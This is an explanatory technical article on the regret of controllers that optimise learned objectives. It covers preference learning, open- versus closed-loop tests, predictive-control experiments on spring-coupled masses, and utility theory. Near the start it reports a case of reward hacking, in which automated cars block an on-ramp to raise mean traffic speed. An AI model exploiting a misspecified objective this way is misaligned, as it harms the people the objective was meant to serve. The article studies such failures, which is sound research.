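# Measuring the regret of a controller that optimises a learned objective

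## The controller, its learned objective and the preference it stands for

A controller is a rule that chooses a system's next action from the state the system is in. Thermostats are controllers, and so is the software that steers an automated car. Many controllers work by optimisation. Engineers supply a function that gives every outcome a number, and the controller searches for the actions that lead to the best number it can reach. Control engineers usually minimise this number and call it a cost. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains controllers by trial and error, maximise it and call it a reward.

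For many tasks, nobody can write down the objective function. A passenger, for example, can tell a smooth ride from a nauseating one without having a formula for the difference. Engineers instead ask people to compare pairs of outcomes or demonstrate the task, and fit a statistical model of the objective to that data. The controller then optimises this learned objective in place of what the people want.

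Optimising an objective in place of the true preference can go badly wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a fleet of automated cars whose objective is the mean speed of motorway traffic. The cars score well by blocking the on-ramp so that other vehicles cannot merge. An engineer wrote that objective by hand, but a learned one can fail in the same way. Regret measures how much worse the controller does than a comparator, often the best possible controller, when both are judged by the true preference.

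### States, policies and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the system is in a state sₜ (for a car, its position and speed and the traffic around it). The controller takes an action aₜ, such as a turn of the wheel, and the dynamics determine the next state, possibly with some randomness. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. In reinforcement learning, the controller is called a policy, written π, and a planner that makes a new plan at every step is also a policy. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

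A reward function R gives each step a number. The return of a trajectory is the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all its steps, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The dynamics or the policy may be random, so the value of a policy is its average return, J(π). The policy's occupancy measure, η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. J(π) is the sum of η(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, so average return is linear in the occupancy measure, as Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) set out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

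A controller with a learned objective involves two reward functions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a true reward that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent does not know this reward and instead optimises a proxy, such as a neural network fitted to people's choices. Here J is value under the true objective and Ĵ is value under the learned one. Higher is better for both, so a cost is minus J. The true objective represents something more basic, people's actual ranking of outcomes.

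### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose that engineers have a recording of a person driving to work and want to know whether their software drives as well as that person. In open-loop evaluation, they replay the recording, have the software propose a path at every moment, and measure how far each proposal is from the path the person took. However poor a proposal is, the next one starts from where the person actually was. In closed-loop evaluation, the software drives, on a road or in a simulator, so if it drifts twenty centimetres to the left, it has to continue from there.

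The *NuPlan* (2021) benchmark, built from recorded traffic, includes both kinds of test. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows a NuPlan scenario in which the two tests give conflicting results. A simple rule-based planner picks a different lane from the human driver, so its predictions lie far from the recorded path and its open-loop score is low, yet it stays on the road throughout the simulation. A learned planner predicts the human's lane and scores well on the recording, but once it controls the car, its small errors compound and it leaves the drivable area.

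The explanation is that the two tests cover different states. Open-loop evaluation scores a policy on the states an expert visited (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*), whereas closed-loop evaluation scores it on the states its own actions lead to. Those states may include situations absent from the training data, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports as a difficulty for learned planners on nuPlan. Open-loop evaluation also penalises a sound manoeuvre just because the human chose a different one.

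Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls closed-loop simulation the gold standard for driving, but adds that it takes hours per model and that results vary a good deal between runs. The quality of the test also depends on the simulated world. In one version of the nuPlan test, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, and in another they react to it. Regret is still a closed-loop quantity, because it depends on the loss in the states the controller actually reaches.

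### Learning an objective from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. To turn the answers into a reward function they assumed that each clip has a hidden score, the sum of the rewards of its steps, and that the difference between two scores sets the probability of each answer:

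P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score 1 − score 2)))

Under this logistic, or Bradley-Terry, model, equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 per cent. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the reward function, the learning algorithm adjusts it until the model's probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the person chose. An answer assigned 95 per cent has a loss of about 0.05, and one assigned 5 per cent has a loss of about 3, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison, and each experiment with real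 people took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

The model uses only the difference between two clips' scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its predictions, and the data cannot determine a zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. They also allowed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. A more basic problem is that people may not add up rewards at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people who compare short clips judge them more by how far each departs from the best available behaviour than by its total reward. If so, interpreting their answers with a logistic model of summed rewards will sometimes be wrong.

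Demonstrations are the other common source of learned objectives. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recordings of someone doing the task. People must be able to perform the task, which rules out, say, moving a many-jointed robot with a very non-human body. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine games. Control engineers have also taken up comparisons. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) used them to fit an objective function for model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly optimises a short plan, applies its first action and replans.

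### What regret is, and what it is easily mistaken for

Write π̂ for the controller that optimises the learned objective and π₀ for the comparator. Then

regret = J(π₀) − J(π̂)

Regret is how much worse the controller scores on the true objective than a comparator, when both run in closed loop from the same starting conditions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use the same difference in *STARC*, their framework for comparing reward functions. If the comparator is the true optimum, regret cannot be negative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a reward function misspecified exactly when its optimal policy has lower true value than the true optimum, so that even perfect optimisation of it leaves positive regret.

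The definition requires the true objective, which engineers usually lack. In experiments, researchers get round this by choosing a true objective themselves, generating the comparisons from it, hiding it from the learner and then using it to score the result. Christiano and colleagues did this in part of their work, and hoped for an agent that did nearly as well as one trained on the real reward. For novel behaviours such as a backflip, they had no such function and could only have people judge how well the agent did.

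Regret differs from the fitting error of the learned objective. The most common measure of fit is accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with the true reward about which member of a pair is better. Accuracy depends on which pairs are tested, and a controller may steer into states that the test pairs do not resemble. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy and regret separately for language models and found that policies optimised for similarly accurate reward models could have quite different regret.

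The numerical distance between reward functions is no better a guide. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it far from the original but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a reward function scaled down almost to zero is close to its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders. Even the ranking does not determine how training will go. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, for a common family of training methods, some errors that change the ranking do no harm, and some that preserve it slow optimisation down.

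The controller's own score, Ĵ(π̂), is also a poor substitute. The controller chose its behaviour to make this score high, so the score would be high whether or not the learned objective is right. If the optimisation is perfect, the shortfall measured by the learned objective is zero by construction. Optimisation also favours outcomes that the learned objective overrates, so the score tends to overstate the controller's true performance.

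The word "regret" has an older use in the study of online learning, where it refers to losses during training. In the standard problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Its cumulative regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the best option's average payoff and that of the chosen option. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts this with simple regret, the gap for the one option the learner recommends at the end. Cumulative regret matters in a trial of drugs for a severe disease, where each wrong choice gives a patient a worse drug, while a cosmetics firm testing several creams cares about the one it ends up selling.

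Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the cumulative regret a learner guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be on some problems, because avoiding poor options during training means learning less about them. A finished controller's regret is simple regret. Both kinds of regret appear in the work of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. They prove that the cumulative regret of one variant of their method grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. That bound does not cover the version they ran, which they judge by the true return of the policies it produced.

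### Three routes

A delivery van carries fragile goods from a depot to a shop. It can take the river road, the ring road or the town-centre street, and its controller chooses the route with the highest learned score. Customers have compared past deliveries, but none crossed a newly broken stretch of the ring road. The table gives the true value of each completed drive and its scores from two learned objectives, P and Q.

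| Route | True value | Score under P | Score under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Ring road | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Town centre | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With objective P, the van takes the ring road. P gives this route a score of 9, the highest available, so the van's regret measured by P is zero. The ring road's true value is 7 and the river road's is 10, so the van's true regret is 3. Under the logistic model, P implies that a customer would prefer the ring road to the river road 73 per cent of the time, while the true values imply that the customer would prefer the river road 95 per cent of the time.

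With objective Q, the van takes the river road and its regret is zero, but the usual checks do not favour Q. Each objective ranks two of the three pairs of routes correctly and gives the route its van takes a score of 9. Q's numerical fit is worse, with an average error of 2.7 points per route against 1.7 for P. Q still produces no regret because it misorders only two routes that the van would not take, whereas P misorders the best route and the one the van takes instead. Regret during training does not distinguish the objectives either, because if the van tried each route once while the engineers gathered data, its cumulative regret was 0 + 3 + 8 = 11, whichever objective they fitted afterwards.

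The regret of 3 has no obvious unit. If customers revealed only that they prefer the river road to the ring road and the ring road to the town centre, true values of 10, 9.9 and 2 would fit their answers equally well, and the regret would be 0.1. The regret also depends on the comparator. Against a driver who always goes through the town centre, the van with objective P has a regret of −5. Whether 3 is a large loss depends on the scale used to normalise it. The figure also covers only one trip, and a year of deliveries could have a small average regret but include one ruinous day. The learned objective caused all of the loss in this example because we assumed that the van predicts each drive correctly and considers every route. A real van with the right objective might still have regret because it misjudged the traffic or stopped searching before it found the river road.

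## A worked case: a predictive controller whose cost is learned from comparisons

Krupa and colleagues carried out the same exercise as in the invented delivery van example, but on a simulated machine. A hidden cost function served as the true objective, and a model predictive controller (MPC) optimised the learned objective.

### The masses and the hidden cost

Springs join three objects in a row. The controller pushes on the two outer objects and has to bring all three to rest at their target positions. The state is six numbers, a position and a velocity for each object, and the action is a pair of forces, each between −1 and 1. The system comes from Krupa, Jaouani and colleagues (2021), in *A sparse ADMM-based solver for linear MPC subject to terminal quadratic constraint*. They gave the outer objects a mass of 1 kg, the middle one 0.5 kg and the springs a stiffness of 2 N/m, and had the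 controller choose new forces every 0.2 seconds. The equations of motion are linear, and the controller plans with the same equations, so none of the loss can come from an inaccurate model.

The method is meant for human judges, but in this experiment a formula gave the answers. The cost of a trajectory of N steps is

φ_N = Σ (xₖᵀQxₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ), summed over k = 0, …, N − 1

where xₖ is the state at step k, measured from the target, and uₖ is the pair of forces. The formula prefers whichever of two trajectories has the lower ten-step cost, φ₁₀. The matrix Q puts a weight of 40 on each squared position and 5 on each squared velocity, and R puts a weight of 0.2 on each squared force. An object 0.1 units from its target therefore adds 0.4 to the cost at every step, twice as much as a push at full force. The formula is an easier judge than a person, because it never makes a mistake and its preferences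 have exactly the form that the learned cost can represent.

Krupa and colleagues recorded 50 ten-step trajectories from random starting states. Each trajectory came from a different linear quadratic regulator, the standard controller for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, with weights drawn at random. The researchers then paired the trajectories at random and used the formula to determine which of each pair was better.

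### From answers to a controller

The learned cost, σ, has the same form as φ₁₀, but with Q and R replaced by unknown matrices that have 24 free entries in total. The fit uses the logistic model described earlier, with the sign reversed because a lower cost is better.

σ scores one trajectory at a time, so the MPC can use it as its objective. An ordinary classifier could take both trajectories as input and predict the answer directly, but it would give the planner nothing to minimise.

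For each number of comparisons, Krupa and colleagues fitted the cost 20 times from different random starting matrices and kept the version with the most correct answers on 500 test comparisons. The controller planned ten steps ahead with this cost and ran for 30 steps from each of 200 random starting states. They scored every run by φ₃₀ with the hidden Q and R. The comparator was the same ten-step controller with the hidden Q and R as its objective. A third controller used random matrices, redrawn for every run.

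In the table, 1 is the comparator's average cost. Since J is minus the cost, average regret is the average cost minus 1.

| Cost given to the controller | Test accuracy (%) | Average cost | Average regret | Highest cost | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Q and R | – | 1.000 | 0 | 4.426 | 0.054 |
| Random | 82.6 | 1.833 | 0.833 | 10.532 | 0.106 |
| 20 comparisons | 92.0 | 1.355 | 0.355 | 5.491 | 0.086 |
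| 60 comparisons | 94.8 | 1.108 | 0.108 | 4.598 | 0.059 |
| 100 comparisons | 95.0 | 1.230 | 0.230 | 5.192 | 0.059 |
| 400 comparisons | 99.4 | 1.043 | 0.043 | 4.536 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 comparisons | 99.8 | 1.013 | 0.013 | 4.404 | 0.056 |

Twenty comparisons removed more than half of the regret that random weights incur, and 1,000 brought it down to 1.3 per cent of the comparator's average cost. Regret fell this far even though the fitted matrices typically had large off-diagonal entries, while the hidden matrices, Q and R, are diagonal.

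Test accuracy is a coarse guide to regret in this table. Random weights contain no information about the preference, yet they rank 82.6 per cent of the test pairs correctly. Between 60 and 100 comparisons, accuracy rises from 94.8 to 95.0 per cent, which is one more pair out of 500, while regret roughly doubles. This is weak evidence that extra comparisons do harm, because the table has only one controller for each dataset size, and an unlucky sample of pairs or a poor fit could explain the rise in regret. There is some sign of a poor fit, since the hidden cost would rank every training pair correctly but the cost fitted to 100 comparisons misranks two. Even so, the two rows show the same mismatch between accuracy and regret that Wen and colleagues found in language models.

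The accuracy figures are probably also too high. Krupa and colleagues used the test pairs to pick the best of 20 fits, which favours a fit that happens to suit those pairs. They also describe all their datasets as random pairs of the 50 recorded trajectories. Fifty trajectories make only 1,225 different pairs, so 1,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs cannot all be different. The closed-loop costs are better evidence in this respect, because the simulations began from newly drawn states.

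### Regret at individual starting states

Krupa and colleagues divided every cost in the table by the same number, the comparator's average over all 200 runs, so the highest and lowest costs are not the worst and best cases of regret. A run that starts with the masses far from their targets has a high cost under any controller, which is why even the comparator has a run with a cost 4.426 times its average. Regret at one starting state is a controller's cost minus the comparator's cost from that same state, and the table does not pair the runs.

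If all the controllers ran from the same 200 states, as the paper's description suggests, the table puts limits on the regret at a controller's worst starting state. The controller with 20 comparisons had a cost of 5.491 at its worst state, where the comparator's cost was between 0.054 and 4.426. Its regret there was therefore at least 1.065, three times its average regret of 0.355, and at most 5.437. With 100 comparisons, the same subtraction gives a regret of at least 0.766 at the worst state.

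For the controller with 1,000 comparisons, the average regret gives no useful lower limit on the largest regret from any one state. An average of 0.013 over 200 runs is a total of 2.6, and the controller could have lost 0.013 everywhere or lost 2.6 from one state and nothing from the others.

### How a learned cost can beat the true one

The highest cost with 1,000 comparisons, 4.404, is lower than the comparator's, 4.426. If both controllers started from the same states, the one using the learned cost had a true cost at least 0.022 lower at the comparator's worst state. Regret against a true optimum cannot be negative, so the comparator would not be optimal everywhere, although it minimises the true cost every time it plans.

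The horizon is a likely reason, because the comparator minimises the cost of the next ten steps but the score counts 30. Motion that remains after the tenth step doesn't affect its plans, so it may use less force now and incur a larger cost later. A controller minimising a cost with slightly different weights could stop the masses sooner and reach a lower 30-step total.

Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, found a much larger effect of this kind in simulated driving. A car that plans five steps ahead comes up behind a slower one. Crossing the lane line has an immediate cost, and the benefit of higher speed comes after the plan ends, so with the true cost the car slows down and stays in its lane. The researchers searched for a substitute cost by running the controller with many candidates and scoring each complete 15-step run with the true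 cost. The best substitute penalised staying in the middle of the lane, so the car changed lanes, and the true cost of the run fell by 86 per cent. Adding a learned terminal cost, an estimate of what will happen after the plan ends, reduced the true cost by 60 per cent without changing the rest of the objective.

Jain and colleagues list three other reasons why planning with the true cost can go wrong: the planner may find only a local optimum, ignore what it will learn before it next replans, or use an inaccurate model. None of these applies to the masses, because with linear equations and a quadratic cost every local optimum is also global, nothing about the future is uncertain, and the model is exact. The remaining reason is the horizon, although Krupa and colleagues did not test it, for example by giving the comparator a 30-step plan. The learned cost's advantage must also be partly luck,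 since comparisons of ten-step costs can at best reveal Q and R, which the comparator already had. If regret were measured against the best possible 30-step behaviour, every controller's average would be at least as large as the table shows, and probably somewhat larger.

### A preference for settling quickly

In the second case study, the learned cost is still quadratic, but no quadratic cost can match the preference exactly. The formula now ranks the trajectory that settles sooner as better. A trajectory has settled once the masses' combined distance from their targets falls to 0.1 or less and stays there. If two trajectories settle at the same step, the one with the smaller peak force ranks higher. The recorded trajectories and the controller's plans are 15 steps long, and Krupa and colleagues removed the limit on the forces.

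| Cost given to the controller | Test accuracy (%) | Median settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.2 | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| 20 comparisons | 90.6 | 16 | over 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 comparisons | 93.6 | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| 400 comparisons | 94.8 | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 comparisons | 94.2 | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

With 20 comparisons, the learned cost was more accurate than random weights, but the controller settled much more slowly. At least one of its runs had not settled when the simulation ended. When the number of comparisons rose from 400 to 1,000, accuracy fell slightly but settling times became shorter. The median settling time in the recorded trajectories was 6 steps, so even with 1,000 comparisons the controller was typically slower than the controllers that produced its training data.

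When Krupa and colleagues dropped the rule about peak force from the preference, 1,000 comparisons gave a median settling time of 5 steps, but the average peak force rose to 6.38, more than six times the limit in the first study. They did not work out the shortest settling time that any controller could achieve, so this study has no regret figure, only a comparison of the learned costs with random ones.

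Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, met a similar difficulty with simulated passengers. Their MPC weighs speed, acceleration and motion sickness, and learns the three weights from comparisons of complete closed-loop drives. One passenger, Zoey, likes speed until her motion sickness reaches 1 on a ten-point scale. Above that, her score drops from at most 1 to −1,000 or lower, and a smooth weighted cost can only approximate this drop. The average score improved in seven of nine combinations of passenger and susceptibility to sickness, but Mo and colleagues report limitations with preferences like Zoey's.

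### Why both trajectories should start from the same state

In the 2025 experiments, the two trajectories in a pair usually had different starting states. The follow-up, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026), compares only trajectories that start from the same state. It explains why with an extreme example, in which one trajectory is the best possible from some distant state and the other starts at the target and stays there. Any judge would prefer the second, but that preference gives no information about how good the first is compared with others from the same starting state.

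A controller chooses only among plans that start from the system's current state. Adding a penalty that depends only on the starting state could completely change how the learned cost ranks pairs with different starting states, but it would not change the controller's behaviour, because every plan it considers would receive the same penalty. Accuracy on mixed pairs therefore partly measures something that has no effect on control. This probably explains why random weights scored over 80 per cent in both studies, because almost any sensible cost gives a higher total to a trajectory that starts further from the target. Mixed pairs can still be informative when the hidden cost has the same form as the learned one, and in the first study 1,000 of them were enough for a regret of 0.013.

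### Asking fewer questions

Hundreds of comparisons are a lot to ask of a person, so El Hasnaouy and colleagues tried to choose the comparisons more carefully. They used the same masses and the settling-time preference, with a stricter distance of 0.05. They began with 20 answered comparisons and added 20 more, one at a time, refitting the cost after each answer.

The first method picks each new question from a pool of 280 recorded pairs. It favours pairs for which the current cost gives a probability close to one half, since those answers are hardest to predict. But two almost identical trajectories always give a probability close to one half, and comparing them is little use, so the method also favours pairs whose trajectories differ from each other and from those in the pairs already answered.

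The second method creates new trajectories by running the current learned controller and a randomly chosen older controller from a starting state far from earlier starting states. The two runs are then compared to determine which was better, so the comparisons involve behaviour that the learned controller produces. The method does not deliberately explore alternatives, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that it can get stuck.

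They compared each resulting controller with one fitted to all 300 answers, running both from 200 starting states. They measured alignment by counting the states from which the resulting controller's run ranked higher under the preference formula.

| Controller | Answers used in the fit | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Preferred to the 300-answer controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
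| All recorded pairs | 300 | 8.86 | 17 | – |
| Questions chosen from the pool | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Newly created trajectories | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |

Both counts are close to half, so by this measure 40 well-chosen answers were about as good as 300. The counts don't measure how much better or worse each run was. The second method's controller was slower on average but still won 98 times, because in 61 of those cases the two runs settled at the same step and it used the smaller peak force. The comparator is also a learned controller, so a win rate near one half doesn't show how far both controllers are from the best possible behaviour.

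The figure of 40 also leaves out some of the judge's work. After each answer, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted the cost twice and kept the version whose longest settling time over ten test runs was shorter. They could make this choice themselves because they knew the hidden criterion. In practice, as they point out, a person would have to compare the two controllers.

A result from Krupa and Bemporad (2026) gives another reason to ask about behaviour close to what the controller would choose. *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences* uses comparisons to find a stable outcome among several decision-makers, one that none of them would want to leave on their own. The learned functions only had to predict preferences correctly near the solution, even if they did not match the true objectives. This may also explain how the fitted matrices in the first study could look so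 unlike Q and R and still produce nearly the same behaviour.

### Comparing settings instead of trajectories

*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) had already used comparisons to tune MPC, but in a different way. Its algorithm, GLISp, proposes a complete set of controller settings, including the planning horizon, the time between steps and the weights in the cost. A person watches the resulting closed-loop run and compares it with the best run so far. GLISp then fits a function that predicts how good each combination of settings is, and chooses the next combination by balancing its predicted quality against its distance from those already tried.

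Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor and on a simulated car overtaking another, with the paper's first author as the judge. Each case took 50 runs and 49 comparisons. For the reactor, the result was similar to that of automatic tuning with a handwritten score. For the car, they had not managed to write a workable score. *C-GLISp* (2021) extends the method by also having the judge state whether a run was feasible and satisfactory, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still describes GLISp as a popular option.

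GLISp learns from complete closed-loop runs of the controller it is tuning, so its data already include the effects of a short horizon. However, every new comparison requires a new run, whereas Krupa and colleagues could reuse 50 recordings.

A similar approach has worked on real walking robots. In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences*, Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues (2021) tuned 12 settings of the two-legged robot Cassie, each with eight possible values, giving about 69 billion combinations. Their stated aim was to minimise cumulative regret, measured by the operator's hidden rating of each combination. Nobody knows those ratings on the real robot, so they used a simulation with a made-up rating to check how quickly the method approached the best settings.

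### What the method does not guarantee

A low average regret in 200 simulations does not prove that the controller will always bring the system to rest. Krupa and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee stability, since it allows almost any function as the learned cost, including a neural network. MPC designers often secure stability with a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a region from which the system can safely reach its target. The controllers in both studies of the masses have no such constraint. Krupa, Jaouani and colleagues noted in 2021 that without one, MPC may be stable only from some starting states, and that it is usually hard to work out which.

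Zhu and colleagues warn that some settings GLISp proposes can make the system unstable, in which case the operator has to stop the run. Mo and colleagues added a separate safety check that can override the learned controller, and it did so in 1.6 per cent of the time steps in training. Their full system had no collisions, but they stress that the check does not formally guarantee safety, because it relies on predictions of what other cars will do.

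Proofs of stability without a terminal constraint do exist. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, build on a condition about V(x), the cost of the best plan from state x. Each step has to reduce V by at least a fixed fraction α of the cost ℓ of that step:

V(next state) ≤ V(x) − αℓ

The condition holds only in a region around the target and for a long enough horizon. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) also emphasises this requirement. Within that region V keeps falling, so the system approaches its target. Perez and colleagues enlarge the region by giving the last part of each plan extra weight.

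The same condition limits the loss. Adding up the inequality over a run shows that α times the total closed-loop cost is at most V at the starting state, which is no more than the cost of the best infinite-horizon plan. If α is 0.8, the controller's cost is at most 25 per cent above that optimum. *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control for Unconstrained and Constrained Linear Quadratic Problems* (Li, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2022) derives other bounds for systems with linear equations and quadratic costs, like the masses.

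With a learned cost, only the first of these guarantees carries over in full. A proof based on the learned cost can still show that the masses come to rest, because that is a fact about their motion. But the limit on the loss applies to the cost used in the proof, so a controller could be within 25 per cent of the optimum by its learned cost and still have a large true regret.

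## How much loss can be measured from a preference ordering

A ranking of outcomes does not determine the size of a loss. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a controller produces B when it could have produced A. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C fit the ranking, and so do utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0. The loss is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If the person always answers consistently, repeating the same comparisons does not show which utilities are right, because both sets imply the same answers.

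A ranking is an ordinal measurement, so it records which outcome is better but not by how much. Regret is a difference between two values, so measuring it requires a cardinal scale. A method that learns from comparisons has to get the sizes of these differences from something besides the ranking. Krupa and colleagues assumed a quadratic cost, which rules out most of the functions that would fit the same answers. The logistic model uses people's inconsistency, so the estimated gap between B and C is larger the more often someone prefers B in repeated comparisons.

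### Asking about gambles

Choices involving risk can also reveal how large the differences in utility are. Suppose the person chooses between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, the person is indifferent when p is 0.9. That value drops to 0.1 if B's utility is 0.1 instead.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences between lotteries determine a utility function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list their four conditions:

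- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

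Preferences meet these conditions exactly when some utility function ranks every lottery by its average utility. The function is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. Regret is a difference in utility, so the constant cancels but the multiplier does not. Regret therefore has no natural unit, although the ratio of two regrets is meaningful.

In the delivery van example, the three routes had true values of 10, 7 and 2. A customer with those values would be indifferent between the ring road and a lottery with a 62.5 per cent chance of the river road and a 37.5 per cent chance of the town centre. The 37.5 per cent is the van's regret of 3 divided by the gap of 8 between the best and worst routes, and it is the same for every utility function that fits the customer's preferences. Preferences between lotteries also show whether two mistakes are equally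 large. Outcome A is better than outcome B by the same amount as C is better than D if the person is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is distinct from how people behave when pursuing it. This distinction answers the objection to the theorem, but it is less useful to an engineer who measures regret by asking people, because their answers are also behaviour.

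### From whole histories to rewards at each step

The theorem gives a utility to each complete outcome. For a controller, an outcome is a whole history of observations and actions, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues prove that one more condition connects the two. Take any two histories and put the same first step, t, in front of both. The strength of the preference between them must change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. Together, the five conditions hold exactly when utility has the form

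u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for the first step. This reward is unique up to a positive multiplier. There is no free constant, because the empty history has a utility of zero.

Some reasonable preferences fail the extra condition. A passenger may not mind which of two lanes the car uses, as long as it stays in one. Being in the right lane is then good if the car was already there and bad if it has just moved from the left, so no reward based on the current step alone can represent the preference. Adding the previous lane to the state solves the problem.

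A limit on an average is harder to accommodate because it can make preferences violate independence. Suppose a passenger wants the highest average speed, as long as average motion sickness is at most 1. Ride X has speed 5 and sickness 1, and ride Y has speed 9 and sickness 2, so only X is acceptable. If a coin flip decides whether the passenger takes the ride or stays at home, with speed 0 and sickness 0, both rides meet the limit on average. The 50% chance of Y gives a higher average speed than the 50% chance of X, so the passenger now prefers Y. No utility function can represent these preferences by its average, so no single regret figure can represent them either. Engineers can still report the loss of speed and the breach of the limit separately.

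### When two reward functions rank all policies alike

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a combination of three changes. The reward may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

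Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The controller receives a bonus when it enters a state and loses that bonus when it leaves. Over a whole discounted run, these bonuses and deductions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where all states have the same potential.

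Redistribution over next states changes how the reward depends on chance but keeps its average the same. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 6 and 4 can be replaced with 4 and 6, or with 5 and 5. No policy can control which of the two states follows, so every policy's average return stays the same. Redistribution can also give any reward to a transition that never happens.

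Potential shaping and redistribution leave regret unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by a constant. A complete ranking of policies therefore determines regret up to a choice of unit. A ranking of A, B and C alone does not, but policies can randomise, so ranking all of them includes ranking lotteries over these outcomes. For example, a policy that produces A half the time and C half the time has a value of 0.5, so it ranks below B if B is worth 0.9 and above B if B is worth 0.1.

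This equivalence holds only for particular dynamics. Two reward functions may rank all policies the same way in a simulator where certain transitions never happen, but rank them differently on a road where those transitions occur.

Sharing optimal policies is a weaker condition than sharing a preference ordering. Suppose the true utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the learned ones are 1, 0 and 0.9. A is best under both, so perfect optimisation gives no regret. But a controller that picks the second-best option under the learned utilities will choose C and lose 1, whereas choosing B would lose only 0.1.

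People usually compare trajectories, while regret compares policies, and neither ranking determines the other. If two trajectories are equally likely under every policy, swapping their rewards of 6 and 4 reverses their order without changing any policy's value. A learned objective can also rank every trajectory correctly and still cause regret. If B has a true value of 0.9 but a learned value of 0.1, and an even gamble between A and C is worth 0.5 under both objectives, the controller prefers the gamble to a certain B and incurs a regret of 0.4. If nothing is random and the optimisation is perfect, ranking the trajectories correctly is enough for zero regret.

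### Measures that need only comparisons

The simplest such measure is the win rate against a comparator. Run the controller π̂ and the comparator π₀ from the same starting state, show a judge both trajectories, and repeat:

W = average of P(judge prefers the trajectory of π̂ to that of π₀)

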